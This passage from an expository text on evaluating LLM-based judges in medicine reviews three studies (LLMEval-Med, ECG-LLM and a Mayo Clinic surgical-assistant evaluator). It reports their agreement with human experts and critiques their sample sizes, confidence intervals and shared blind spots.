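An average over tasks, like an average over ratings, can hide a failure. In *LLMEval-Med*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers to Chinese medical questions using checklists written by experts. It agreed with human graders about whether an answer was usable in 92% of cases overall, but much less often for medical text generation, which includes writing clinical documents and material for patients. There, GPT-4o mostly erred by passing texts that the human graders had judged unusable. Zhang and colleagues used human scores for that category instead. They had revised the checklists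 and prompts after studying cases of disagreement, so the 92% may be somewhat too high if it includes those cases.

Evaluators can also be too strict. Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, used DeepSeek-R1 to grade answers about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. A cardiology expert then checked 20 of its verdicts:

| DeepSeek-R1's verdict | Expert: correct | Expert: partly correct | Expert: incorrect |
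|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 1 | 3 |

More than half of the answers that DeepSeek-R1 marked wrong were at least partly right, so its grades would understate how good the generator was. Ahrens and colleagues conclude that its verdicts on correct answers match human evaluation well. But 13 confirmed verdicts are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%, and three acceptable answers out of seven are compatible with a rate anywhere from 10% to 82%. The check revealed a problem, but it was far too small to measure it or to show that the other verdicts were reliable.

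### A narrow task with clear rules

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a more limited task. Its evaluator checks a Mayo Clinic virtual assistant that answers patients' questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. The evaluator first decides whether the question is within the assistant's scope, and then whether the assistant answered or declined appropriately. It receives approved medical guidance, worked examples and rules for borderline cases.

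The test was also better designed than most. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions, then left it unchanged for 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians independently classified each exchange into one of four categories, and a third helped settle disagreements when necessary. The evaluator chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. The table combines the four categories into two, appropriate and inappropriate responses.

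| | Physicians: inappropriate | Physicians: appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 322 | 50 |
| Evaluator passes | 35 | 878 |

The evaluator missed 35 of 357 inappropriate responses (9.8%), almost the same as the share of errors missed in the German audit. Its main advantage is that it wrongly flagged only 5.4% of the appropriate responses. A clinic's staff could therefore review every flagged response without being overwhelmed, but they would not see the inappropriate responses that the evaluator missed.

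This evaluator would also save far more expert labels than MedVAL-4B. Dorner and colleagues' formula gives a saving of about 70%, which is consistent with the theorem because the evaluator is right 93% of the time and the assistant only 72%. If the assistant improved until only 5% of its responses were inappropriate, the saving would fall to about 39%, and about half of the flagged responses would be false alarms.

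The task may be easier than the kappa suggests. Inappropriate responses include those where the assistant had no answer because it couldn't find the information, and these are probably easier to recognise than a wrong dose. The results aren't broken down by how dangerous each response was, so the 35 misses could be mostly trivial or mostly serious. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed more than 11 on average.

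The assistant and the evaluator both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots. The evaluator has access to a separate collection of medical guidance, which reduces this risk only for questions the guidance covers.
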